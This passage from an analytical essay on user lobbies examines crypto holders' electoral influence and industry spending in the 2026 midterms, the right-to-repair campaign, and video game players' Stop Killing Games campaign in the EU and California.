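These questions are easy to answer yes to because they cover crypto on its own. Respondents give nothing up by agreeing, and could say the same about dozens of other issues. Stand With Crypto also found that 74 percent of owners would be more likely to support a candidate who favors "clearer regulations", but hardly anyone favors unclear ones. Polls for the industry's opponents can have the same fault. *New Bipartisan Polling Shows Voters are Concerned about Crypto Influence* (Lake, Mermin and colleagues, 2026), a memo published by a critic of the industry, reports that voters of all political leanings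 worry about crypto's influence, but people who worry about an issue when a pollster raises it may not vote on it.

An April 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters shows how much the wording of a question affects the apparent importance of crypto. The polling firm Public Opinion Strategies conducted it for CoinDesk, a crypto news outlet. Asked to rank issues, 1 percent of voters put crypto first, the lowest share for any issue, according to Tradebytes (2026). Asked directly how important crypto was to the election, 3 percent called it the single most important issue and another 22 percent called it important. Forty percent said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who shared their views on crypto. The 1 percent figure is more believable because CoinDesk depends on the industry for its readers and had no obvious reason to want a low number.

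In an independent poll by POLITICO and the firm Public First, 4 percent of Americans said they would take a candidate's position on crypto into account when voting, according to Cryptonewz's *Only 4% of US Voters Care About Crypto at the Ballot Box*. Among the 19 percent who had ever traded crypto, only 7 percent said it would sway them, which is about 1.3 percent of the public.

In a House race with 300,000 voters, 1.3 percent is about 4,000 people. If they would otherwise split evenly between the candidates but all vote for the pro-crypto one, 2,000 people switch sides and the margin moves by 4,000 votes, or 1.3 percentage points. That could decide a very close race, but it is near the most that holders could do on these figures, because people overstate how much a single issue will move them and some of those 4,000 would vote for that candidate anyway.

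The small number is less surprising given how little crypto most people own. In the CoinDesk poll, 27 percent of voters had at some point invested in, traded or used crypto, but 12 percent held less than $1,000 of it, 9 percent held between $1,000 and $10,000, and only 2 percent held more. By Olson's reasoning, even people with more than $10,000 in crypto have little reason to spend time on politics, and someone with $500 in an app may hardly think about crypto when voting.

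Stand With Crypto says 52 million Americans own crypto. That is about one adult in five, close to the share in the POLITICO poll who have ever traded it. In the Federal Reserve's yearly household survey, which covers only the previous twelve months, far fewer adults reported holding or using crypto, 12 percent in 2021 and 7 percent in 2023. Many people in the supposed bloc bought some crypto once and no longer hold or use it.

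The industry's advertising also suggests that its strategists don't expect crypto to win votes. Fortune's 2024 article noted that the super PACs never mentioned the subject in that year's battleground races. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* described something similar in the 2026 campaign, and Kopecki found that the ads were often about taxes or immigration. In the Illinois primaries of March 2026, crypto and AI groups promised to fight President Trump and only occasionally alluded to their industries, according to Fortune (2026). Few viewers are likely to connect these ads with Fairshake, because most of its ads carry the name of Defend American Jobs or Protect Progress.

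A campaign with tens of millions of dollars and a large bloc of single-issue voters would surely mention the issue somewhere, even if not in its television advertisements. Those reach everyone, and most viewers own no crypto, so it makes sense to use them to talk about something else and to reach holders by text message. According to White, when Coinbase employees questioned whether a crypto voting bloc existed, Chris Lehane, a political consultant on the company's board, replied that they would simply invent one.

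None of these polls can show how holders actually voted. That would require comparing holders with similar people who own no crypto, in races where the candidates clearly differed on it. On present evidence, some holders care enough to vote on crypto, but they are probably too few to matter outside the closest races, and politicians have had more reason to fear the firms' money than the holders' votes.

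### The midterms of November 2026

Published totals for crypto's spending on the 2026 elections range from about $168 million to $200 million. PaidForPolitics' *Who is spending to shape crypto regulation?* counts $168.1 million in federal filings through November 11. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites just over $170 million from White's tracker. Kopecki already had $176 million through October 20, and *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026), written the day after the election, gives roughly $200 million.

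The counts agree closely on Fairshake and its affiliates, which had spent $150.8 million by October 20 and about $155 million by November 11. For smaller groups, Kopecki adds around $25 million, while PaidForPolitics includes only two, totaling $13.5 million. PaidForPolitics also leaves out $70 million that crypto groups gave to other political committees, and adding part of it would bring the total to $200 million. Lang and Price did not explain their figure, so about $170 million is the safer number for money spent directly on races.

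Some totals are much larger because they start from what donors gave. Citation Needed's *Money flow*, a page from White's project, traces $387.1 million from crypto and AI companies and people connected with them, but much of that went to party committees or sat in reserve. Transfers between affiliated groups also make it easy to count the same dollar twice. Fairshake had paid out $169.5 million by mid-October, but $139 million of that went to its own affiliates, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Estimates $176 Million in U.S. Crypto Midterm Spending* (2026).

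The industry spent more on the Ohio Senate race than it had on any other race in its history. Crypto groups spent about $40 million supporting the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, and $24 million opposing Brown, who was trying to return to the Senate. Brown won decisively. In Wisconsin, voters also removed Bryan Steil, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee on digital assets, despite nearly $2 million in crypto spending on the race.

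Fairshake's spokesman replied that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent, and pointed to Nebraska, where the Republican senator Pete Ricketts kept his seat after Fairshake spent $13.5 million against the independent Dan Osborn. The claim is accurate, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorts the races by how close they were. Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. (White's count differs from Fairshake's by a race or two.) About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. Winning 10 of 18 is about what would be expected by chance, and the 74 safe races are almost no evidence of influence, because those candidates would have won without help.

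White also counted the results for crypto and AI super PACs together the morning after the election. The side they supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by then. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. A chart in the same article gives slightly different totals, $74 million out of $92.4 million, but on either count more than 70 percent of the money went to the losing side. This is a rough guide to what the money achieved, because the two industries had somewhat different aims and AI money was on both sides of some questions. AI companies had explicitly modeled their largest super PAC network on Fairshake.

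Democrats did well nearly everywhere in 2026 and took control of Congress, so Fairshake's losses don't show that voters punished crypto. Democrats were already ahead in July, when Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 percent of registered voters favored a Democrat for Congress and 37 percent a Republican. Fairshake's network had spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats, and another $36 million opposing Democrats, so a strong Democratic year was bound to go badly for it. Brown lost in a Republican year and won in a Democratic one, so both results are weak evidence about Fairshake's power.

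Primaries are a somewhat better test because the candidates belong to the same party, so a national swing toward one party matters less. Crypto groups spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it, or 64 percent, went to winners. But they also spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in Illinois's Democratic Senate primary, and she won both the primary and the seat. According to Lang and Price, some progressive candidates successfully attacked their opponents for their ties to crypto, so the money had begun to hurt candidates in Democratic races.

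The industry had already lost its most important vote of the year. On September 15 the Senate declined, by 49 votes to 50, to take up the Clarity Act, which would have set rules for the wider crypto market. Most of the opposition came from Democrats. The motion failed even though the industry could put pressure on them through Stand With Crypto's 2.7 million advocates and Fairshake's millions of dollars.

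### The five dates for holders and firms

Truman's theory fits the firms well, because trade associations appeared as regulators turned to the industry, and the firms built their election operation after the SEC's campaign against them. Walker's theory about patrons better explains the holders. They had their own organization in 2012, with help from companies, but it soon failed. They got a large one only when an exchange with a great deal at stake created it.

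| Event | Holders | Firms | Basis and doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass use | 2021 | Does not apply | The Federal Reserve found that 12 percent of adults had held or used crypto; the share later fell below 10 percent |
| First organization | 2012 | 2014 | The Bitcoin Foundation had individual and corporate members; without it, the date for holders is 2023 |
| First serious threat | 2015 | 2014 | New York proposed its license in 2014, and exchanges withdrew from customers there in 2015 |
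| First political arm | 2014 or 2023 | 2014 | The Bitcoin Foundation hired lobbyists in 2014; Coinbase launched Stand With Crypto in 2023, the year Fairshake also began |
| First policy win | 2025, jointly with firms | 2025 | Congress repealed part of the broker rule in April and passed the Genius Act in July; some states, such as Wyoming, had passed friendly laws earlier |

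## Owners who want to repair their devices

Thirteen American states have passed laws requiring manufacturers to help owners and independent shops repair their products. The campaign for these laws has never had money on the scale of the crypto industry's or a membership like the National Rifle Association's. Small repair businesses started the campaign, which is a borderline case of a user lobby.

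### What keeps repair with the manufacturer

Repairing a phone or a tractor takes parts, instructions and, increasingly, software. *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes how manufacturers restrict repairs, drawing on a 2021 report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and antitrust law. Some refuse to sell spare parts or special tools. Others keep manuals and diagnostic information from outsiders, or write warranties that discourage repairs by anyone else. Many also use parts pairing, which Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the ‘Right to Repair’ Landscape in 2026* (2026) defines as using software to link a component to one device. After a shop installs a working replacement screen, for example, some features may stay off until the manufacturer authorizes the screen.

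Manufacturers say these restrictions protect their intellectual property and their customers' safety. The FTC accepted that intellectual property matters but found many of the other justifications less persuasive.

Cars have similar locks. Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly surveyed independent mechanics for *Closing Shop* (2026) and found that 88 percent had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked the software for it. All three authors campaign for repair laws, and mechanics with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share may be lower.

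Most owners have little at stake. *Right to Repair Legislation*, from The Repair Association, the campaign's main organization, estimates that repairing things instead of replacing them saves a household $330 a year. By Olson's reasoning, hardly anyone would lobby a legislature for that, but a repair shop might, because it may have to close if it can't get parts. Some owners also have more to lose, such as a farmer whose tractor breaks down during the harvest or someone who can't leave home until a technician fixes their wheelchair.

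### The car law that others copied

Independent garages were the first to seek a law. Carmakers had begun steering emissions repairs to their own dealers in the 1990s, when cars got computerized emissions controls. Members of Congress filed the first car-repair bills in 2001, but none became law. In 2012 Massachusetts voters approved a ballot measure that required carmakers to share diagnostic and safety information with owners and independent shops. It won 87.7 percent of the vote, according to *Right to Repair Progress*, a chronology by iFixit, which publishes repair guides and sells parts.

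Computer repairers were looking for a remedy at the same time. Their trade owed much to a 1956 antitrust settlement that made IBM sell its machines, which it had previously only rented out, and let others repair them. The restrictions on IBM ended in 1996. In 2010 the software company Oracle bought the server maker Sun Microsystems and blocked independent repair of Sun's machines, even under existing contracts. The Repair Association's *Our Mission and History* says the repairers considered suing Oracle but found the price "astronomical", at $2 million or more. Fairshake later spent about five times as much against one Senate candidate.

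In July 2012 a delegation of repairers led by Gay Gordon-Byrne, who had worked in computer leasing, asked the US Department of Justice to investigate Oracle. Officials replied that they would need a complaint from a harmed customer, because the repairers were Oracle's competitors, and advised the delegation to seek a law. Within two weeks the Massachusetts legislature passed its own version of the car-repair measure. The repairers copied it, replacing "automobile" with "digital electronic product".

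They founded the Digital Right to Repair Coalition in July 2013, with an association of computer service firms taking the lead. Gordon-Byrne, who became its executive director, said in Shareable's *New Coalition Lobbies for the Right to Repair* that small businesses in different industries had each thought their problem was unique. iFixit later helped relaunch the coalition as the Repair Association, which it described as a voice for "the entire repair industry".

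### Bills filed and laws passed

The first electronics repair bill, in South Dakota in 2014, failed. Supporters tried again in four states in 2015, and All About Circuits' *The Champions of Right to Repair* (2017) counted active bills in eight states by February 2017. No state passed an electronics repair law until 2022.

The figures below draw on that count and on the Repair Association, iFixit, Faegre Drinker and four other sources. The 2023 figure comes from the consumer group PIRG's *Half of U.S. states looking to give Americans the Right to Repair* (2023). The medical equipment magazine 24x7 (2025) gives the number of bills for 2025, and Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) gives the number for 2026. Fair Share's *More than one-quarter of Americans covered by Right to Repair in 2026* is the source for the Oregon wheelchair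 law.

| Year | Bills | Laws passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No count | Massachusetts (cars) |
| 2014 | South Dakota | None |
| 2015 | Four states | None |
| 2017 | Eight states by February | None |
| 2020 | No count | Massachusetts (data that cars transmit) |
| 2022 | No count | Colorado (powered wheelchairs), New York (electronics) |
| 2023 | Half the states by February | Colorado (farm equipment), Minnesota and California (electronics), Maine (cars) |
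| 2024 | No count | Oregon and Colorado (electronics) |
| 2025 | About 50 bills in 24 states | Washington (electronics, and separately wheelchairs), Texas and Connecticut (electronics), Maryland, Nevada and Oregon (wheelchairs) |
| 2026 | More than 50 bills in 22 states | Kansas (electronics), Maine (a follow-up on cars) |

Lists of these laws differ slightly. Morgan Lewis, for example, cites a California wheelchair law that Faegre Drinker leaves out.

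Six of the roughly 24 states with repair bills in 2025 passed a law, and in 2026 Kansas was the only new state to pass one. Counting bills instead of states understates the campaign's success, because legislators often file the same proposal in both chambers. Washington's two laws of 2025, for example, began as four bills.

In early 2025, Wisconsin became the last of the 50 states to have a repair bill. One American in five then lived in a state with an electronics repair law, according to iFixit. PIRG figures republished by Fair Share put the share living under any kind of repair law at 25.75 percent on January 1, 2026, and at least 35.5 percent once the Texas law took effect that September. The PIRG figures include Nevada, where the law covers only wheelchairs and similar devices.

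Few of these owners know about their new rights. Consumer Reports' *Do You Have the Right to Repair?* (2025) describes a survey of 2,016 adults in which 76 percent were unsure whether their state had a repair law. In the five states that had an electronics repair law at the time, 71 percent were unsure.

### Winning with little money

Gordon-Byrne's strategy was to file nearly the same bill in many states at once. In Vice's *Gay Gordon-Byrne Is the Ringleader of the Right to Repair Movement*, she said manufacturers could send lobbyists to one or two capitals, but pressure from "10, 12, 16 bills" would be hard to ignore. A standard bill also saves the campaign work, because supporters can reuse the wording and the answers to manufacturers' objections. The Repair Association still offers legislators a template, which it revised for 2026 to cover newer kinds of software lock.

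The association also joined national organizations of state legislators to meet potential sponsors. It recruited local supporters for each bill, including a computer repairer in New York and a farmer in Nebraska. By early 2017 more than 27,000 people in three states had written to their legislators. One New York senator was surprised to find that he knew many of the constituents who had complained about being unable to fix their iPhones. A letter takes little effort, but a few dozen can stand out to a state legislator, who has far fewer constituents than a member of Congress.

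Repair laws appeal to both parties. Oregon's bill passed 42 to 13 in the House and 25 to 5 in the Senate, and Republican-led Texas passed its law a year later. The Repair Association says 84 percent of Americans support repair laws. That figure alone would be weak evidence, for the same reason as the crypto industry's polls, but Massachusetts voters approved car-repair measures in 2012 and 2020, and Maine voters approved one in 2023 with 84 percent of the vote. A ballot measure suits a large group whose members care only a little about an issue, because they can vote on it without giving up anything else they want from a candidate.

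One state's law can also change what a company does elsewhere. After the Massachusetts vote, carmakers agreed in 2014 to share the same repair information nationwide. In return, the trade group for independent repair and parts businesses promised to stop pushing for state car-repair laws. The agreement left out telematics, the data that cars send to manufacturers over the cellular network, so supporters went back to Massachusetts voters in 2020 and won again. Carmakers sued. A federal judge dismissed their remaining claims in February 2025, but their appeal was still pending in July 2026. Some electronics makers, however, provide repair materials only in states that require them to.

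### How manufacturers weakened the laws

New York's legislature passed a strong electronics bill in June 2022, but manufacturers lobbied the governor, and the version she signed that December was much weaker. It lets manufacturers sell a cheap component only as part of an expensive assembly, which can make a repair too costly to be worthwhile. It may also let them keep using software locks, because it doesn't require them to license their intellectual property. The fine is $500 per violation, compared with up to $25,000 in Minnesota.

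Exemptions weakened other bills. The first five electronics laws all leave out video game consoles, and most leave out farm equipment and medical devices. Each exemption makes a bill easier to pass because the exempted industry has less reason to fight it, but owners of the exempted products then have to campaign again.

Manufacturers also began to offer model bills of their own. Texas lawmakers based their law on one from TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association, two industry groups, according to Waste Dive. The law gives manufacturers up to a year after a product's first sale in Texas to supply parts and manuals. Manufacturers may also require remote authorization or an internet connection before a part will work, as Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026) warned repair shops. But the law is stronger than earlier ones in letting owners insist on a repair when the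 manufacturer offers a replacement.

States have done little to enforce the laws. Most of the laws leave enforcement to the state attorney general, and Techdirt reported in August 2026 that no state had yet acted against a manufacturer. PIRG checked 25 products that the laws clearly cover and could not get a manual for 48 percent of them and found no spare parts for 44 percent, according to TechNation. Colorado allows private lawsuits, and Acme Revival, a company that connects owners with repair technicians, sued three manufacturers there in 2026. Bode, a technology writer, described these as the first lawsuits under the state's repair laws.

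### Why some companies changed sides

Apple and HP endorsed California's bill in 2023, and Google became a prominent supporter of repair laws. Google's head of consumer hardware operations, Steven Nickel, told Waste Dive that manufacturers worried less once they saw that the bills didn't require them to give away trade secrets. iFixit attributes the companies' support to public pressure and years of testimony that rebutted their claims.

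Both explanations are plausible, but they leave out the companies' interest in shaping laws they could no longer stop. Once New York and Minnesota had acted, large manufacturers had to prepare parts and manuals anyway, so another similar law would cost them little, though a strict one could still cost them a lot. Apple supported California's law, which doesn't ban parts pairing, but strongly opposed bans on the practice elsewhere. Google supports the bans, so companies in the same industry can have different interests.

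### The REPAIR Act and other federal bills

A similar compromise is now before Congress. Two members of the House introduced the REPAIR Act in February 2025 to give vehicle owners control of the repair data their vehicles produce. On May 21, 2026, the House Energy and Commerce Committee replaced it with a narrower text, according to CollisionWeek's *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Codifies Industry MOUs* (2026). The new version would write the 2014 agreement and a 2015 agreement for commercial vehicles into law and let the FTC enforce them, but it drops the requirement to share telematics data.

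The committee approved the wider vehicle bill containing this text by 48 votes to 1. In *Congress Should Retain House-Committee Passed “REPAIR Act” Language (H.R. 7389)*, the car dealers' lobby NADA asked Congress to keep the narrower version. Supporters hoped to attach the bill to a highway bill before federal highway programs expire on December 11, according to the opinion article *Trump backs the freedom to fix. Now Congress must act* (Stratmann, 2026). Members of Congress have also introduced repair bills for electronics and wheelchairs, but those have made less progress.

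Farmers have gained more from the courts than from Congress. In July 2026 the tractor maker Deere settled an antitrust suit by the FTC and several states, agreeing to give farmers and independent repairers the same resources as its dealers for ten years. It had agreed in April to pay $99 million to settle a related class action.

### Whose lobby it is

The Repair Association calls itself "a coalition of business interests" that chose to fight for consumers as well. Vice found that most of its members were repair companies with fewer than five employees. Its founders recruited consumers because legislators listen to voters, and they needed that support to win anything for their businesses.

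Owners and repair shops usually, but not always, want the same law. If a manufacturer replaces a broken device for free, many owners will be satisfied, but repair shops lose the work. Connecticut's law makes unauthorized shops tell customers in writing that they are unauthorized and whether they use secondhand parts, which helps owners but burdens shops. The 2014 car agreement is a more serious example, because a trade group gave up campaigning for further state laws that owners might have wanted. In 2023, advocacy groups made similar promises to four makers of farm equipment in return for repair access.

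PIRG and Consumer Reports are closer to a user lobby because they don't earn money from repairs, but they are general consumer groups that took up repair along with many other causes. Farmers also had organizations, and the Iowa Farmers Union's president spoke in favor of an Iowa repair bill in 2026. But farmers need their tractors to earn a living, so they have much more at stake than the owner of a broken phone.

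The Repair Association is therefore best described as a trade lobby whose aims most owners share. Suppliers back Stand With Crypto, whereas the businesses behind the Repair Association compete with manufacturers for repair work and, like owners, need the manufacturers' parts and software. Ordinary owners provided letters and votes, but the campaign produced no large owners' organization.

### The five dates for owners of electronics

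Truman's theory fits the repair businesses well, because they organized within three years of Oracle's policy change. They already had trade associations, which spared them much of the work of finding members and raising money. Salisbury's account also fits, since Gordon-Byrne did much of the early organizing.

| Event | Date | Basis and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Mass use | 1980s for computers, 1990s for mobile phones | The decades when use became ordinary; cars reached that point in the 1920s |
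| First user organization | None clearly qualifies | Repair trade groups founded the Digital Right to Repair Coalition in 2013 |
| First serious threat | 2010 | Oracle blocked independent repair of Sun's servers; phone owners lost access more gradually |
| First political arm | 2014 | The coalition and iFixit worked on the South Dakota bill; both represent businesses as well as owners |
| First policy win | 2022, jointly with repair businesses | Colorado's wheelchair law and New York's weakened electronics law; iFixit also credits an earlier campaign with legalizing phone unlocking |

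## Video game players

About three in four Europeans play video games, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens’ Initiative* (2026). Players far outnumber gun owners and crypto holders, and many talk to one another online every day. Yet for most of their history they had no large, lasting lobby. A small American association opened in 2006 and dwindled. A campaign against publishers that shut down games began in 2024 and was still becoming a permanent organization two years later.

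### Violent games and the two groups of 2006

US senators held hearings on violent video games in December 1993, after the release of *Mortal Kombat*, a gory fighting game. Publishers responded in 1994 by forming a trade association, now the Entertainment Software Association (ESA), and a board that gives games age ratings. Congress passed no restrictions, but in 2005 Illinois, Michigan and California made it illegal to sell or rent certain violent games to minors. Federal judges blocked all three laws before they took effect.

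The laws threatened publishers and shops, which faced fines and lost sales, much more than they threatened players. Adults could still have bought any game they liked, and the people who would have lost access were too young to vote.

In 2006 the ESA set up the Video Game Voters Network, which asked adult players to write to their legislators. The network later had hundreds of thousands of members by its own count, but joining was free and took a minute. It was company-led mobilization, because the game companies' trade association started and funded it.

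The Entertainment Consumers Association was an independent user lobby. Hal Halpin, who had run the game retailers' trade association, founded it in July 2006 to give players a lobby, which publishers and retailers already had. It charged members $19.99 a year, refused money from game companies, and lobbied Congress and state legislatures, but stayed out of elections.

It also offered members discounts on games and magazines, cheaper insurance and a job board, but nothing as exclusive as the National Rifle Association's surplus army rifles. In December 2009, after some people exploited a partner's coupon codes, it began requiring members to cancel by mail, without telling them about the change. This made the consumer group look like the companies it criticized. It restored online cancellation within weeks.

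Tax records suggest that the association became small. The nonprofit database Cause IQ lists no full-time employees and a short tax form that only groups with receipts under $200,000 may use. At $19.99 per member, that limit allows for at most about 10,000 members paying full price. The association last reported revenue in 2018, and Siviq's *Entertainment Consumers Association Inc* lists the association's debts as about 505 times its assets.

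It had lost its main cause years earlier, in June 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down California's law by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The Court held that the First Amendment protects video games as it protects books and films, and that California had not shown that violent games harm minors. The ruling applied nationwide, so other states could not simply pass the same law.

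The publishers' and retailers' associations brought the case, and the Consumers Association only filed a supporting brief. Players who had never joined gained as much from the ruling as members who had paid dues for five years.

Players did act together in 2014, but not as a lobby. In Gamergate, an online campaign that began that August, people who called themselves gamers harassed women who made or wrote about games, including the developer Zoë Quinn and the critic Anita Sarkeesian. Many participants said they aimed to expose corruption in games journalism. They also wrote to advertisers, and Intel temporarily withdrew its advertising from a trade website. Gamergate targeted individuals and websites, not laws. It had no official leaders or membership, and it left no organization that could speak for players.

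### The shutdown of The Crew

The next threat came from a publisher, the French company Ubisoft. In December 2023 it stopped selling *The Crew*, a 2014 racing game, and announced that it would switch off the game's servers on March 31, 2024. People could play most of the game alone, but it needed a connection to those servers, so every copy stopped working. Ubisoft refunded only recent buyers, and in early April it began revoking the licenses of people who had bought the game.

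Ross Scott, an American who makes YouTube videos about games, had criticized such shutdowns for years. On April 2, 2024, he launched Stop Killing Games, a campaign for laws requiring publishers to leave games playable when they stop supporting them. Publishers could, for example, add an offline mode or let players run their own servers. The campaign does not ask publishers to keep their own servers running forever.

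Scott thought an American court precedent on software licenses made the United States a poor place to start, so he encouraged players to complain to consumer agencies in France and Australia and to sign petitions in Britain and the European Union. The British petition passed the 100,000 signatures needed for Parliament to consider a debate, which it held in November 2025. The minister sympathized but said that making every game playable after its shutdown would fundamentally change how companies develop games, and the government declined to amend the law.

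### How a European Citizens' Initiative works

A European Citizens' Initiative is a formal request to the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws. It goes through five steps:

1. The Commission registers the request after checking that it doesn't clearly fall outside its powers.
2. The organizers have a year to collect a million signatures. They must also reach a minimum number in at least a quarter of the member states, which means seven of the 27.
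3. National authorities verify the signatures.
4. The organizers submit the initiative, meet the Commission and speak at a public hearing in the European Parliament.
5. The Commission has six months from submission to announce what it will do and give its reasons. It does not have to propose a law.

The minimum number of signatures for each country is its number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the total number of seats. When the Commission registered the players' initiative in June 2024, the Parliament had 705 seats. Malta, with six, needed 4,230 signatures, and Germany, with 96, needed 67,680. The rule stops a campaign from succeeding with support from only one or two large countries.

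The players' initiative was officially called Stop Destroying Videogames because Scott wanted to avoid the word "kill" in a debate about games. Its signatures arrived unevenly.

| Date | Signatures |
|---|---|
| July 31, 2024 | Collection opens |
| End of September 2024 | More than 350,000 |
| June 2025 | About 450,000 |
| July 3, 2025 | 1 million |
| July 20, 2025 | 1.4 million |
| July 31, 2025 | About 1,448,000 at the close |

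After its first two months, the initiative took almost nine more to gain another 100,000 signatures. Scott partly blamed Jason Hall, a streamer known as Pirate Software, who had attacked the campaign in a video. In a reply published on June 23, 2025, Scott accused Hall of misrepresenting the initiative and said he expected it to fail. YouTubers with far larger audiences, including PewDiePie and jacksepticeye, then supported the initiative. It gained more than half a million signatures in the ten days after Scott's reply.

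The recovery came mainly because a quarrel between two internet personalities brought the subject to people who had never heard of it. The approaching deadline probably helped too, but publishers had not suddenly become worse. A forecaster who looked only at how much players stood to lose would have missed both the long stall and the recovery.

National authorities accepted 1,294,188 signatures, 89 percent of those submitted, and the initiative met the minimum number of signatures in 24 countries, according to the European Commission's *14th valid initiative ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’ submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026). Only 13 earlier initiatives had been declared valid. The official check makes the count more reliable than an advocacy group's own tally. Even so, the accepted signatures represent fewer than one in 200 European players, and signing takes little effort.

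### Why the Commission refused

At the Parliament's hearing on April 16, 2026, Scott compared the terms on which publishers sell online games to an insurance policy that the insurer can cancel at any time, for any reason, without a refund. He argued that publishers charge a single price with no expiry date because buyers would pay less if they knew when a game would stop working. He said that 93.5 percent of 400 discontinued games the campaign had examined were unusable.

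Publishers answered through two trade groups, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation. They told the Commission that a general duty to keep games playable could force them to rebuild games to work without their servers, anti-cheat systems and ways of charging players. Many games also contain music, brands or software that the publisher has licensed for a limited time. Players might be less safe on servers that no company supervises. Scott had already called Video Games Europe "ideologically opposed" to players keeping their games, according to AV Club's *Stop Killing Games Founder Says European Publisher Group Is Lobbying*.

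The organizers replied that they wanted the rule to cover only future games, which developers could design from the start with the end of support in mind. Consumer groups added that some single-player games connect to a server only to verify the purchase, so publishers could easily keep them working.

On June 16, 2026, the European Commission declined to propose a law. It concluded that the duty the organizers wanted "would not be proportionate", which in EU law means that the burden would be too great for the aim. It gave these reasons:

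- **Intellectual property.** Copyright holders may decide how and for how long others use their work, and a duty to hand over server software could expose trade secrets.
- **Commercial freedom.** Companies generally have the right to stop providing a service.
- **Cost.** Publishers would have to pay for engineering, testing and renewed licenses at a time of heavy layoffs in the European industry.
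- **Safety.** Unsupported games could expose players to security risks and damage the publisher's reputation.
- **Existing law.** Companies must already tell buyers how long a contract lasts, and buyers may be entitled to some of their money back if a service ends too early.

The Commission's reply is strongest on large online games, where servers run much of the game and third parties own some of the software. It is less convincing on games that need a server only to verify the purchase. The Commission acknowledged that such games exist but did not explain why a narrower law for them would be disproportionate. It also did not estimate what the proposed duty would cost.

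The right to a refund is also limited. In the Commission's example, a buyer pays in advance for five years and the company ends the service after four, so it owes a refund for the fifth. On a €50 game, that would be €10. Most games have no stated lifespan, so the amount depends on how long the buyer could reasonably have expected the game to last. The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on how to decide that. Few people would go to court over €10, and the consumer groups told the Commission that players mostly want the game rather than a refund.

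The Commission offered talks by the end of 2026 on a voluntary code of conduct for shutting down games. The code could encourage clearer warnings in online stores, but it would not oblige publishers to release offline modes or server software (The Express Tribune, *Stop Killing Games campaign falls short as EU rejects proposal*, 2026). The campaign called the decision "not unexpected". The European Pirate Party, an ally of the campaign, said in *European Commission Rejects Legislative Action on “Stop Destroying Videogames” Initiative* (2026) that consumers needed more than a voluntary approach.

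### The next attempts in Brussels and California

Scott insisted that change was still coming (Bailey, *EU rules against Stop Killing Games*, 2026). The campaign turned to the European Parliament, which can amend what the Commission proposes. It wanted to amend the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection bill (Techdirt, *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU*, 2026).

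The Commission published that bill on November 11, 2026. It would ban the sale of loot boxes (packs of random in-game items) to minors and require games to show prices in real money. Petrov (2026) noted in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* that keeping discontinued games playable is not among the bill's main measures. The campaign therefore has to persuade members of the Parliament to add such a rule, then hope it survives negotiations with the member states.

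A bill in California had come closer to success. Assemblymember Chris Ward introduced the Protect Our Games Act in February 2026 with the campaign's support. According to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 1921 (Ward)* (2026), the bill would require a company to give 60 days' notice before ending a service that a game needs, and then either help buyers keep playing or refund them. The bill exempted subscription and free-to-play games.

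The bill passed the Assembly by 43 votes to 16 in May. LegiScan's *CA AB1921* (2026) records that it failed in a Senate committee on June 29, with four members in favor, three against and four abstaining. It needed six of the eleven votes, so the abstentions defeated it. The committee agreed to let it come back, but *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) reports that California's two-year session has since ended, so supporters will need a new bill.

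The ESA lobbied against the bill. VGC's *US bill requiring paid games to be playable after they shut down* reported the ESA's claim that private servers infringe publishers' intellectual property and lack their safety standards. A campaign volunteer complained that the ESA had made misleading claims to senators, and said the campaign had no American budget and no paid staff in California. The volunteer promised to return with money and lobbyists and to seek bills in other states. Engadget's *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote* reported that the campaign was also considering a federal bill.

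The vote shows that a million European signatures could not put electoral pressure on senators in Sacramento. Abstentions attract little attention, and senators who abstained had no reason to expect players to punish them. Stand With Crypto, by contrast, grades members of Congress on their votes.

### From a petition to an organization

The campaign began preparing for this kind of work before it lost either contest. In February 2026 Scott announced that the campaign would set up organizations in the EU and the United States for long-term lobbying, partly so that it could continue without him, according to heise's *“Stop Killing Games” becomes an NGO*. Moritz Katzner, a German political operative, leads the European work. Gamer's Voice, a British company, took on the same role in the United Kingdom that May. In August, Stop Killing Games listed directors by name on its website but said it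 would publish bylaws only once its organizations were "legally finalized".

The campaign has taken up other causes. It backed a lawsuit that the French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir filed against Ubisoft in March 2026 over *The Crew*. In August it joined a Dutch case against Sony, which plans to stop selling PlayStation games on disc in 2028. In September it opposed a proposed EU law on children's internet use. Scott believes the law would make private game servers effectively illegal, although how far its binding rules cover games is disputed. A campaign with several causes has more reason to keep a permanent staff than one with a single petition.

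The campaign's clearest success so far came from Ubisoft, which added an offline mode to *The Crew 2* in October 2025 and promised one for the next game in the series. Pressure from the campaign was part of the reason, according to heise. This helps players, but it does not change the law, and Ubisoft did nothing for people who had bought the original game.

### Why players organized so late

Until 2011, players could rely on publishers to defend violent games in court. Publishers wanted to sell the games that players wanted to buy, and they had the money to fight, so players had little reason to pay the Consumers Association for the same defense.

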